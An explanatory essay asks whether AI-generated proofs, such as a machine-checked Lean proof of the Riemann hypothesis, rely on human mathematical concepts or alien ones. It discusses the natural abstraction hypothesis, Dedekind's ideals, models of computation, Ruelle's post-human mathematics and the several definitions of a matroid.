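# Will AI mathematics use human concepts or alien ones?

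## What the question asks

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning from agreed assumptions, called axioms, to the statement being proved. For most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following its argument, so anyone who had checked one more or less understood it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof, 17 million lines of computer code, with the company's model Claude. Within a day other mathematicians had confirmed by machine that the code proves the hypothesis, but none of them could explain how. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the checking, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest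 challenge* that everyone knows the proof is correct, "but we just don't know what the proof is".

The obvious question about such a proof is what ideas it contains. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prized this problem partly because they were fairly sure it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. People have usually solved hard problems by setting intermediate goals and inventing concepts. Some of these concepts, such as groups, or the ideals that stand in for numbers where ordinary factorisation fails, turn out to be useful far from the problem that prompted them. Perhaps any solver strong enough would need the same concepts. Or perhaps these concepts suit humans because of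 our small working memories and particular history, and a machine would use different ones.

### The parts of a proof

A definition states what a word means. For example, a whole number n is odd if there is a whole number k with n = 2k + 1. Leonardo de Moura, the computer scientist who created the proof-checking language Lean, uses this example in his talks, along with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. To prove the theorem, we expand the square as (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which has the form the definition requires.

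A lemma is a minor statement proved for use in a larger proof. The fact about odd squares is a lemma in the ancient proof that no fraction equals the square root of 2. Suppose some fraction p/q, in lowest terms, equals the square root of 2. Then p² = 2q², which is even, so by the lemma p cannot be odd. That means p = 2r for some whole number r, so q² = 2r², and q is even by the same lemma. But the top and bottom of a fraction in lowest terms cannot both be even, so no such fraction exists.

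A sub-goal is an intermediate statement or construction that a solver aims for on the way to a harder result. In this proof, the sub-goal was to show that p and q are both even. Evenness does not appear in the original claim, so somebody had to guess that it was the property to aim for. The sub-goals that guided the search often don't appear in the finished proof, though the lemmas do.

The largest of these units is the general object, a concept defined for use across many problems. A group, for example, is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must meet three conditions: the grouping of a long combination makes no difference, one element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers under addition form a group and so do the rotations of a cube, so a theorem about all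 groups covers both. A set with such a rule, whether or not it meets the three conditions, is called a magma, and Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* describes the group as one kind of magma. The dispute is about why mathematicians singled out groups from the endless kinds of magma.

The definition of a general object can depend on many layers of other definitions. Kevin Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that Buzzard and two colleagues had to combine more than 3,000 other definitions to define a single modern object, the perfectoid space, in terms a computer could check. Much of the difficulty of research lies in finding such definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls that the hard part of one of his own theorems was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding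 a framework in which it was easy to express. Neither the proof nor the exact statement gave him trouble.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

AI researchers call the idea that different minds would arrive at the same concepts the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), divides it into separate claims in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

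One claim is that only a little of the information in a small region of the universe makes any difference far away, so a summary with few dimensions is enough for most purposes. Wentworth's example is a water bottle, which contains roughly 6 × 10²³ particles, yet six numbers describe its position and a handful more describe the lid. Another claim is that these summaries are mostly the concepts people already use. The third is that many different kinds of mind, under pressure to perform well in this world, would arrive at roughly the same summaries.

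The three claims are not equally well supported. Wentworth supports the claim about the world with a result he calls the telephone theorem. In a world where things act directly only on their neighbours, noise destroys all information over long distances except what each step conserves almost perfectly. He had no theorem for the claim about learners at the time of the interview, and said that the mathematics did not yet deal with which agents would converge. He offered indirect evidence instead. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, although there are far too many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples for trial and error to pick out the right one, so the baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts.

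He also conceded that good performance alone does not force a system to use sensible concepts. A system could scramble its inputs, hold what looks like noise, unscramble it to produce its outputs, and still behave optimally. If learners do converge, something else must cause it, and Wentworth guesses that it is a preference for strategies that keep working when the data or the internal settings change a little. The claim about the world also doesn't imply the claim about learners, because several quite different summaries might serve equally well.

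Wentworth's argument is about the physical world and depends on physical facts about distance, local interaction and noise, which pure mathematics lacks. He does count some mathematical ideas, such as Shannon's measure of information, as natural abstractions, and he expects them to be easier to pin down than water bottles because they require no data about our particular universe. But that concerns how to find them, and gives little reason to think that every solver would. By analogy, a natural abstraction in mathematics would be a concept that many kinds of learner reach because of how the subject is structured. The sign of one would be convergence, meaning that solvers reach it without copying each other. We would need separate evidence that the analogy holds.

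### Four levels at which a proof could be alien

A proof can be familiar in one respect and bizarre in another, so "human or alien?" is too coarse a question to ask about a whole proof.

The question is partly about which statements a mathematician or a machine cares to settle. In autumn 2024 Tao wrote down thousands of possible laws for magmas and asked, for every pair, whether the first law implies the second. That made 22 million questions. According to Quanta Magazine, more than 50 participants, some of them using AI, answered nearly all of them within a couple of months. Tao called each law, taken alone, "a boring object", and hardly anyone would have asked most of these questions one at a time. The answers need not be exotic, however, because a small table of products is often enough to show that one law does not imply another.

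A solver also defines concepts. Before people had negative numbers, subtracting three from two made no sense. A solver that never invented them might keep its accounts in pairs, writing (2, 3) for two received and three owed. Its notes would look odd, but one sentence would be enough to translate them, so its concept is really ours. An alien framework is a body of concepts with no reasonably short translation. An example would be a property of functions that a machine uses in a thousand proofs, but that takes several hundred conditions to state, none of which matches anything with a name.

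The route is the path that an argument takes through the concepts. To show that the first n odd numbers add up to n², one person divides a square into L-shaped borders, while another uses induction, checking that n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October 2026 proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis uses many things that "people had toyed with" but never put together. By his description, the proof took a new route through mostly old material.

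The last element is the written presentation, which can be unreadable in an AI text even when nothing else about the text is strange. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 1637 claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checkable version that Claude had written in eleven days. It is more than five times as long as the main library of computer-checked mathematics, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. Anthropic (2026) counts 29,511 theorems in it, and about 10.5 million lines when automatically generated filler is excluded. No one will read all of it, yet the statement is nearly four centuries old, and the concepts and route come from mathematics that people had already published. Buzzard, who has a grant to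 do the same job by hand, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

So length is poor evidence of alien thinking. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, which is not much longer than a machine rendering of an argument that number theorists have known for thirty years. How a proof is written also depends partly on habit. Heather Macbeth (2025), also of Imperial College, has described a style of computer-checked proof with few steps, each calling a standard algorithm for a precise purpose. People find this style hard to write but easy to read, and she had seen few AI-written proofs that used it.

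### Lean, Mathlib and what a check establishes

The code in these cases is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. De Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for showing that software has no bugs. Lean's large outer layer translates what a person or an AI has written, including any shortcuts, into a very small formal language. A compact program called the kernel then checks each step in that language against the rules of logic. Programmers have written more kernels in other languages because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

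Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. People organise it, and it is in effect a catalogue of general objects defined by humans, with thousands of theorems about them. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the functions central to the Riemann hypothesis and a formal statement of the hypothesis. Alpöge's code builds directly on Mathlib, so at least its starting vocabulary was human, whatever it later constructed.

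Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, Buzzard listed on his blog what to ask when someone announces a proof checked in Lean: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) went through the list and reported that the proof passes every check. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools had matched its final theorem to Mathlib's statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof, including two formally verified never to accept a false one.

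The question about flaws is practical. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a few bogus lines that earned Lean's usual tick marks. They used a function that extracts part of a text. When given an extremely distant position, the function returned an empty text according to its logical definition, but the compiled program returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel was sound. The proof worked only because it relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. A command that lists a proof's assumptions reveals this, because it shows an extra one beside Lean's three standard axioms.

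No software can determine whether a statement is the one people had in mind. According to Lean's reference manual, a check shows that a statement has a proof, but cannot show that it is the intended statement. This difficulty arose with OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Independent checkers passed the proof, but Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians went on arguing over whether it answers the original question.

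A proof may satisfy all four of Buzzard's questions and still leave readers with no idea why the result is true. Lean's website, for example, has a proof of Euler's four-square identity, that the product of two sums of four squares is also a sum of four squares. The whole proof is the word "grind", which starts a general-purpose automatic search. It is correct, but a reader learns nothing from it. A century after Euler, William Rowan Hamilton invented the quaternions, numbers with four components and a rule for multiplying them. The square of a quaternion's size is the sum of the squares of its components, and the size of a product is the product of the sizes. Writing that last rule out in components gives Euler's identity. Lean's kernel would accept either proof, but only the one using quaternions suggests where to look for similar results.

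Digestion means turning a correct argument into one that people can explain, shorten and reuse. Three days after the Riemann announcement, Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. What people will find when they digest proofs like this one depends on which of three positions is nearest the truth. The first is that hard problems determine the concepts needed to solve them, so any successful solver ends up with much the same general objects that people have found or would have found. The second is that those objects reflect human minds and history, and that machines will come to build alien frameworks of their own. The third is that today's AI works with human concepts because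 it learned them from human mathematics, and that its proofs are hard to follow mainly because they are badly explained.

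## The case that hard problems force the same concepts

People who think that hard problems force the same concepts on every solver start from obstacles. A solver gets stuck because of some fact about the subject that would stop anyone. Getting past the obstacle means taking that fact into account, and on this view a concept such as the ideal is just a way of doing so. A solver could work out each case from scratch instead, but the work would soon become enormous. The history of ideals comes close to the best evidence this view could have, which is a case where people with different aims met the same obstacle, built different devices to get past it, and then found that the devices did the same job.

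### How factorisation fails

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order. Both 4 × 15 and 6 × 10 break down into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, for example. Nineteenth-century number theorists wanted to use the same fact in larger systems of numbers. One such system consists of the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers (negative ones and zero included) and √−5 is a number whose square is −5. Adding or multiplying two of these gives another. But here 6 comes apart in two ways:

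6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

This would be harmless if the four factors split further into the same pieces, but none of them can be split. The proof uses the norm, a whole number defined by N(a + b√−5) = a² + 5b². The norm of a product is the product of the norms, and only 1 and −1 have norm 1. Since 2 has norm 4, splitting it without just factoring out 1 or −1 would need two factors of norm 2. But a² + 5b² = 2 has no solution, because b would have to be 0 and 2 is not a square. Splitting 3, which has norm 9, would need two factors of norm 3, and a² + 5b² = 3 has no solution either. The other two factors, 1 ± √−5, have norm 6, so splitting one of them would need a factor of norm 2 and another of norm 3. Since 2 also differs from 1 ± √−5 by more than a sign, the two factorisations are different.

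A toy system shows the kind of problem this is. Suppose we knew only the numbers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and so on, each 4 more than the last. Then 441 would be both 9 × 49 and 21 × 21, and we couldn't split 9, 21 or 49 any further because the system lacks 3 and 7. Something also seems to be missing from the system with √−5, but it is less obvious what.

### How ideals repair it

Richard Dedekind's answer, published in 1871, was to replace each missing number with the set of numbers it would have divided. An ideal is a set of numbers in the system that contains the sum of any two of its members, and the product of any member with any number in the system. The ideal P = (2, 1 + √−5) consists of all numbers of the form 2x + (1 + √−5)y, where x and y are in the system. These are exactly the numbers a + b√−5 for which a + b is even. Two more ideals complete the repair. Q = (3, 1 + √−5) contains the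 numbers for which a − b is a multiple of 3, and Q′ = (3, 1 − √−5) contains those for which a + b is a multiple of 3.

To multiply two ideals, we multiply each number in one bracket by each number in the other and take the ideal that the results generate. For P times P the results are 4, 2 + 2√−5 and −4 + 2√−5. These are all multiples of 2. Subtracting the third from the second gives 6, and 6 − 4 = 2, so P² is the set of all multiples of 2, written (2). For Q times Q′ the results are 9, 3 − 3√−5, 3 + 3√−5 and 6. These are all multiples of 3, and 9 − 6 = 3, so QQ′ = (3). For P times Q the results are 6, 2(1 + √−5), 3(1 + √−5) and (1 + √−5)². These are all multiples of 1 + √−5, and the difference between the middle two is 1 + √−5, so PQ = (1 + √−5). Similarly, PQ′ = (1 − √−5).

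Both factorisations of 6 are therefore groupings of the same four pieces:

(2)(3) = (P · P)(Q · Q′)

(1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) = (P · Q)(P · Q′)

The pieces don't break down any further, which Lynn shows in *Unique Factorization of Ideals* by counting remainders. Division by 2 leaves four possible remainders in this system. P is larger than (2) but smaller than the whole system, so it must leave exactly two, and no other ideal can lie between P and the whole system. Lynn also proves the general theorem that in any number ring (the full system of whole-number-like elements in a field of this kind), every ideal factors into prime ideals in exactly one way.

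### Three devices for one job

Ernst Kummer had found a repair before Dedekind, in the 1840s, for numbers built from the roots of 1, and Leopold Kronecker found another for the general case. Mazur (1977), reviewing *Ernst Edward Kummer, Collected Papers*, calls the three concepts "successive, distinct discoveries" and says that the discoverers had such different intentions that, from their own points of view, the concepts look almost independent.

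Kummer arrived at his ideal numbers through calculation. To test whether a known prime factor divided a number, he could multiply that number by another, carefully chosen one and look at the coefficients of the result. According to Mazur, he then saw that he could construct the test even when the factor did not exist, and decided to treat the tests themselves as the factors. In our example, his "ideal number" for P would be the rule "check whether a + b is even". Kummer compared such factors to fluorine, which chemists of his day knew from its compounds but could not isolate.

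Dedekind complained that Kummer had defined what it means to be divisible by an ideal number but had never said what the ideal number was. Defining it as a set of existing numbers answered this complaint. According to *Dedekind on Higher Congruences and Index Divisors, 1871 and 1878* (Gouvêa and Webster, 2021), Kronecker always preferred particular elements to collections, and he used polynomials with extra unknowns instead. In his style, P becomes 2 + (1 + √−5)u, where u is a placeholder. Multiplying this by its mirror image, 2 + (1 − √−5)u, gives 4 + 4u + 6u², and the largest number dividing all three coefficients is 2. The same calculation for Q gives 9 + 6u + 6u² and 3. P leaves 2 remainders and Q leaves 3, so the polynomials carry the same information as the sets.

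Dedekind proved, with difficulty, that Kummer's ideal factors and his own ideals correspond one to one, as *Richard Dedekind y la arquitectura del continuo aritmético* (2019) recounts. Each ideal consists of zero and the numbers that the corresponding ideal factor divides, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ideal number* explains.

If we halve Kronecker's coefficients and write the result with two unknowns, we get 2x² + 2xy + 3y². Carl Friedrich Gauss had classified expressions like this in 1801, with quite different questions in mind. By his rules, two essentially different expressions go with √−5, this one and x² + 5y². The first matches the ideals in our system that, like P, are not the multiples of any single number, and the second matches those that are. Mazur infers from a letter that Gotthold Eisenstein, another number theorist, had noticed the link between Gauss's theory and the failure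 of factorisation before Kummer's paper of 1844.

### What exactly was forced

For our system, the route that failed is a much quicker way to find the primes. The number √−5 solves x² + 5 = 0. If we consider only remainders on division by 3, x² + 5 is the same as x² − 1, or (x + 1)(x − 1). These two different factors correspond to the two different primes into which 3 splits. On division by 2, x² + 5 is the same as (x + 1)², and (2) is likewise a square. So a line or two of school algebra gives the whole pattern without any ideals.

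Anyone who knew Kummer's work would hope to use the same method everywhere: choose one number that generates the system, take its polynomial, and factor that. Gouvêa and Webster report that Dedekind spent a long time trying to prove that a suitable generator exists for every prime, but sometimes none does. Kronecker said that he had found a counterexample in 1858, inside the numbers built from the thirteenth roots of 1. In that system 3 has four different prime factors, each leaving three remainders. The method would need a polynomial with four different factors x − c, but division by 3 leaves only three possible values for c, so no generator works. Dedekind and Kronecker both cited this difficulty to justify their more elaborate theories. Yegor Zolotarev later tried to extend Kummer's method directly, found that it would fail for finitely many primes, and eventually worked out another way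 around the problem.

Dedekind and Kronecker also agreed about which numbers to admit. In the system a + b√−3, the number 4 is both 2 · 2 and (1 + √−3)(1 − √−3), and this time ideals do not restore unique factorisation. Adding (1 + √−3)/2 to the system does. This number counts as a kind of whole number because it solves x² − x + 1 = 0. Both men realised that they had to work with all the numbers of this kind in a field, now called algebraic integers. Kummer did not face this question because the numbers he happened to study already included all of them.

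The arithmetic determined the right system of numbers, the primes into which each number factors, and how often each prime occurs, but only for someone who wanted to restore unique factorisation. It left open whether to define a prime as a test, a set or a polynomial. Mathematicians call this kind of equivalence between definitions cryptomorphism.

### Computation and counting

The theory of computation has an even clearer example. In the 1930s several logicians tried to define exactly what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, in which everything is a function and calculating means substituting one expression into another. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, described the recursive functions, defined by equations that derive new values from known ones. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on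 a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules.

The three systems look nothing alike, yet Church, his student Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they define the same functions, by showing how to translate a calculation in one system into a calculation in another. Later models of general computation, including ordinary programming languages with unlimited memory, have produced the same class. The claim that this class is also what we informally mean by "calculable" is not a theorem, because the informal idea has no exact definition. People believe it mainly because so many attempts have agreed. As with ideals, the approaches agreed on the concept's boundary but differed in style, so a function that is easy to write in the lambda calculus may need a long and ugly table on a Turing machine.

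Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, tried to find out what a search through such processes would find first. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) describes how he and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing all possible Turing machines, starting with the smallest sets of rules. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

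Minsky argues that a small set of rules can have a vast number of consequences, and that there are too few small sets of rules to produce every slight variation on those consequences. Anything that resembles a simple idea is therefore either identical to it or much more complicated. He called this the sparseness principle, and illustrated it by trying to build arithmetic without the number 4. If 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9, and after enough of these changes we have the old numbers under new names. If we instead make 139 and 145 equal, then 6 must be zero and 4 + 5 must be 3. That system is valid, but we couldn't use it to count sheep. Minsky concludes that an alien mind, having evolved by trying simple things before complicated ones, would have exactly our arithmetic.

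He extends the argument, more cautiously, to sub-goals, the first item on his list of what any fast problem-solver needs. He sees no way to prove that every intelligent solver must break problems into easier ones, and argues only that we know of no other idea of comparable power.

Minsky calls his arguments very weak and says that sparseness must fail at some point, where complicated things "can have all kinds of variations and alternatives". The order of discovery also depends on the notation. Every general model of computation can express counting, but a list of the shortest lambda expressions would produce concepts in a different order from a list of the smallest Turing machines. The experiment makes it hard to imagine a mathematics without whole numbers, but ideals would appear so late in any such list that we have to rely on the history for them.

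### What shared concepts depend on

A more recent version of the case, the 2026 LessWrong post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, draws an analogy with biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to move fast through water. The post argues that different learners likewise arrive at the same concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. The most universal pressure is that computing uses energy, which favours concepts that compress information. Arithmetic is one such concept, since a learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 need not store separate facts about apples, sheep and coins. The post predicts that aliens who live under our physics would have arithmetic and geometry, but would be more likely to have concepts like chairs and promises if they had studied Earth or learned from human data.

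But the shark's shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same water and look nothing like sharks. By analogy, the post argues that concepts depend on the learner's physical scale and senses, whether its data came from people, its internal design, how it was trained, and probably the simpler concepts it already has. In the post's main example, from machine vision, human-like concepts appeared only with the right design. Ordinary image classifiers label photographs of apples as people do, but after someone imperceptibly alters a few pixels, they label the apple a toaster with high confidence. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. To fool these, an attacker had to make changes that people could recognise, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur.

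*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* presents this as a weaker claim than Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, because similar learners may agree on a concept that isn't a feature of the world. One reader replied that the two claims are hard to separate, since wings would not keep evolving without the physical laws that make flight possible. The reply has some force in mathematics. Two image classifiers can agree on every photograph tried so far and still disagree on the next one, whereas Dedekind's correspondence with Kummer's factors covers every case, including those neither man had examined. When mathematicians can prove such an equivalence, they know that the agreement doesn't depend on which examples they checked. But they still don't know whether a learner with a different "spine" would have arrived at anything like the concept.

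### Moving the definition from physics to mathematics

As it stands, Wentworth's hypothesis doesn't apply to these examples, so it can't supply the general theory they lack. It relies on information in Shannon's sense, where one thing carries information about another if learning the first changes the probabilities of the second. A weather report carries information about tomorrow's traffic because both could have been different.

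Mathematical facts could not have been otherwise. The trillionth digit of π follows from how π is defined, and every fact about P follows from the rules for adding and multiplying. A reasoner who knew all the consequences of the axioms would give every provable statement probability 1 and every refutable one probability 0. Learning whether one of these statements is true would never change the probability it gave another. The best summary of any piece of mathematics would therefore be empty, and the definition could not single out ideals or anything else.

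The AXRP interview with Wentworth discusses a similar puzzle in physics, which is where probabilities come from in a deterministic universe. One answer is that observers do not know the starting positions of all the particles. That answer does not apply to mathematics, because a mathematician knows the axioms but lacks the time to work out what follows from them.

So a mathematical version would have to use the uncertainty of a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the reasoner wants to know which of a thousand long products of numbers a + b√−5 lie in P. Before calculating, it is unsure about every one. But P is prime, so a product lies in P exactly when at least one of its factors does, and the reasoner only needs to know whether a + b is odd or even for each factor. That one bit per factor is enough for products of any length, which looks a lot like Wentworth's short summary that is useful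 far away.

Turning the resemblance into a theory would require a rule for giving probabilities to unproved statements. The rule could not depend on the concepts the reasoner already has, or the theory would count those concepts as natural. The theory would also need a replacement for distance. The number of steps in a proof is an obvious candidate, but it changes with the lemmas we allow. The hardest requirement would be a proof that reasoners with different methods and different amounts of time end up with the same summaries, which Wentworth did not have even for physics.

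We could also drop probability and rate a concept by how much it shortens other proofs. Gwern, in *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, compares mathematics to a standard library in programming, which is good if it makes everyone else's code shorter. By this measure, an ideal is a more useful concept than an arbitrary set of numbers. But the rating depends on which proofs we want to shorten, and so far people have chosen them.

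### Shared teachers and chosen problems

A sceptic can say that the discoverers of ideals were hardly independent. Kronecker was Kummer's student, and Kummer described his discoveries to him in letters as he made them. Dedekind set out to generalise Kummer's work, and published his theory in a supplement to the lectures of his teacher, Dirichlet. *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* shows that Kummer's invention grew out of Carl Jacobi's work on the roots of 1. Church and Turing worked on different continents, but even they were both answering David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical method could decide every statement of logic.

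The mathematicians' common education does rule out treating the three theories of factorisation as three separate experiments. But it would explain a common method better than it explains what happened. They all inherited Kummer's method, and when it broke down, Dedekind and Kronecker went in different directions and paid little attention to each other. Gouvêa and Webster note that in 1882 Kronecker gave his student Kurt Hensel, as a thesis topic, the problem of when the quick method must fail, although Dedekind had published the solution four years earlier. Hensel published his own solution in 1894, apparently independently, though he cited Dedekind's paper and it is unclear how closely he had read it. The mathematical limits they faced, such as there being only three remainders on division by 3, did not depend on their education.

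The reply can't show that these were the only possible repairs. People with the same training may all overlook the same alternative, and a historical record of only human work will not reveal it.

A more serious objection is that an AI may not work on the same problems. Mathematicians introduced ideals to restore unique factorisation, a problem that a solver with no interest in factorising would never take up. On Gwern's account, most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than the facts themselves and are of no use for anything else. Over many generations, mathematicians who worked on such facts attracted no followers, while those whose results others could reuse did. If so, the wide usefulness of groups and ideals is partly a survivorship effect, because we see the concepts that fitted the problems our predecessors kept. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) raises a related doubt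 about AI, that current systems are converging on the world as filtered by human instruments and theories.

One answer is that some of these questions are very close to arithmetic, such as which primes have the form x² + 5y². The number 29 does, since it is 3² + 5 · 2², but 7 does not. Gauss's other expression, 2x² + 2xy + 3y², gives 7 when x and y are both 1. Anyone who tabulates squares can come across this question, and sorting the primes into the two kinds already brings in the distinction between ideals that come from a single number and ideals like P. If Minsky is right that every mind finds the whole numbers, the question is only a few steps from something every mind has.

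Mathematicians also used ideals to solve problems that nobody had in mind when Dedekind defined them. In 1882 he and Heinrich Weber used them to study algebraic curves, where the "numbers" are functions and the prime ideals correspond to points on the curve. This is easier to understand if arithmetic and geometry share a structure that ideals capture. Survivorship can explain why we remember the definition, but not why a device for repairing arithmetic also fitted geometry.

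The objection hardly matters for a machine working on the Riemann hypothesis, because people posed that problem and the machine has to answer it as posed. The case for forced concepts therefore applies fully to whatever the problem requires. The case is much weaker for a machine that chooses its own questions. Such a machine would probably count, but it might never need to factorise numbers.

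## The case that machines will build other concepts

People who expect machines to build other concepts argue that much of what mathematicians write down suits the human brain, and that a machine with a different kind of memory would have little use for it. Ruelle (2013) made this argument in *Post-Human Mathematics*, before any computer did creative mathematics, and drew an analogy with chemistry. Chemists once believed that only living things could make organic compounds, but Friedrich Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828. Chemists have since made a vast range of organic compounds, generally by different methods from those a living cell uses. Ruelle likewise expects computers to become creative at mathematics, probably by different methods from ours.

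His reasons come from John von Neumann's comparison of computers with brains. A brain is slow, makes mistakes, does many things at once and can hold only about seven digits in short-term memory. A computer is fast and reliable and has a large memory. People therefore write mathematics in units of a few lines and use definitions to keep the units small, while a computer could handle a unit of 100,000 pages. The contrast is less sharp today, since language models also make mistakes and run on highly parallel chips, but the difference in memory remains.

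Ruelle describes two possibilities. The first is that a computer proves an interesting theorem by an argument that has no reasonably brief translation into human language. He counts the proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, as an early example. The second is that the statement of the theorem has no brief translation either. We could tell that such a theorem was important because it would imply conjectures we do understand, but we could not make sense of the theorem itself. The second possibility would require an alien framework, whereas a proof may be impenetrable simply because it is long. At worst, he writes, we would watch the computer as a chimpanzee might watch a scientist reading a book on Galois theory, a branch of advanced algebra.

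Ruelle also gives a reason to doubt this. Some short statements have only extremely long proofs, and any solver that avoids repeating long proofs will build new results on old ones. So part of the structure of mathematics has a logical cause. The rest comes from the human taste for short, understandable and interesting arguments. Ruelle leaves open whether logic or taste matters more.

### Concepts as a remedy for weak calculation

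*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) explains why concepts are useful to a reasoner with limited computing power. Suppose we remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? We learn almost nothing by trying arrangements, because each failure rules out only that arrangement. But every domino covers one light and one dark square, and the two missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so no arrangement works.

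In this essay, a concept is anything that changes how a solver searches for a solution. An implicit concept changes which moves the solver tries first, like a chess player's feeling that a position is dangerous. An explicit concept adds a new move, such as counting colours, and has a name. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding success, produces implicit concepts. The Go program AlphaGo became stronger than any human player this way, without naming anything it had learned.

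The argument for a different machine mathematics then has four premises:

- People cannot manage long searches, so they invest in explicit concepts that shorten them. Asvin G. writes that human mathematics is "concept-heavy precisely because human computation is weak".
- Machines can search much further than people.
- Training by reward gives machines implicit concepts and no reason to name them.
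- Long searches guided by implicit concepts can replace explicit concepts even on hard problems.

The conclusion depends on the last premise. If that premise is false, machines will have to invent explicit concepts too, however fast they are. Asvin G. thinks it often is false in mathematics, because some problems need a step that the old language cannot express. For example, a computer could settle the question for an ordinary chessboard by trying every arrangement, but the same question arises for every square board with an even number of squares along each side. Colouring answers it for all these boards at once, whereas a search through arrangements would never end. Solvers can also share explicit concepts and combine them into new ones, which would be as useful to a team of AI agents as it is to people.

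The four colour theorem lies between these extremes. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used an idea to reduce infinitely many maps to 1,482 configurations, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them. Mathematicians disliked this, and in 1997 another team reduced the number to 633. A machine that calculates quickly might have stopped at 1,482, or at a million. How far a solver can replace ideas with calculation depends partly on formal results about the length of proofs. But replacing ideas this way only leads to a mathematics with fewer named concepts than ours. It gives no reason to expect strange ones, since a network might use the colouring idea without naming it.

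### Many definitions of one object

Machines might also choose different definitions for the objects we already have. Venkatesh (2025) discusses this possibility in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, using Garrett Birkhoff's term "cryptomorphism".

The standard example is the matroid, a general object that captures what independence means in several branches of mathematics. Take three arrows in a plane, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1), no two of which are parallel. A set of arrows is independent if we cannot make any of them by stretching, reversing and adding the others. Any two of these arrows are independent, but all three together are not, because c = a + b. We can record this in four ways:

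| Description | What it lists | For the three arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sets | every independent set | the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |
| Bases | the independent sets that we cannot enlarge | {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} |
| Circuits | the dependent sets that become independent if we remove any member | {a, b, c} |
| Rank | the size of the largest independent set inside each set | 0 for the empty set, 1 for each single arrow, 2 for each pair and for all three |

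Any row determines the others. If we know only the circuit, we can find the independent sets, which are the sets that do not contain it. The largest independent sets are the bases, and the rank of any set is the size of its largest independent subset. If we know only the ranks, we can find the independent sets by taking the sets whose rank equals their size.

In general, a matroid is a finite set together with a family of subsets, called independent, that obeys three rules. The empty set is independent. Every subset of an independent set is independent. If one independent set is larger than another, we can enlarge the smaller with some element of the larger and it stays independent. A matroid can also be defined by rules for its bases, its circuits or its rank, and those rules look nothing like these. Rank suggests dimension, while circuits suggest loops. The three sides of a triangle form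 the same matroid as our arrows, with the closed loop as the circuit. Two solvers who had each learned a single, different definition might take a while to notice that they were discussing the same object, although there is a short translation between the definitions.

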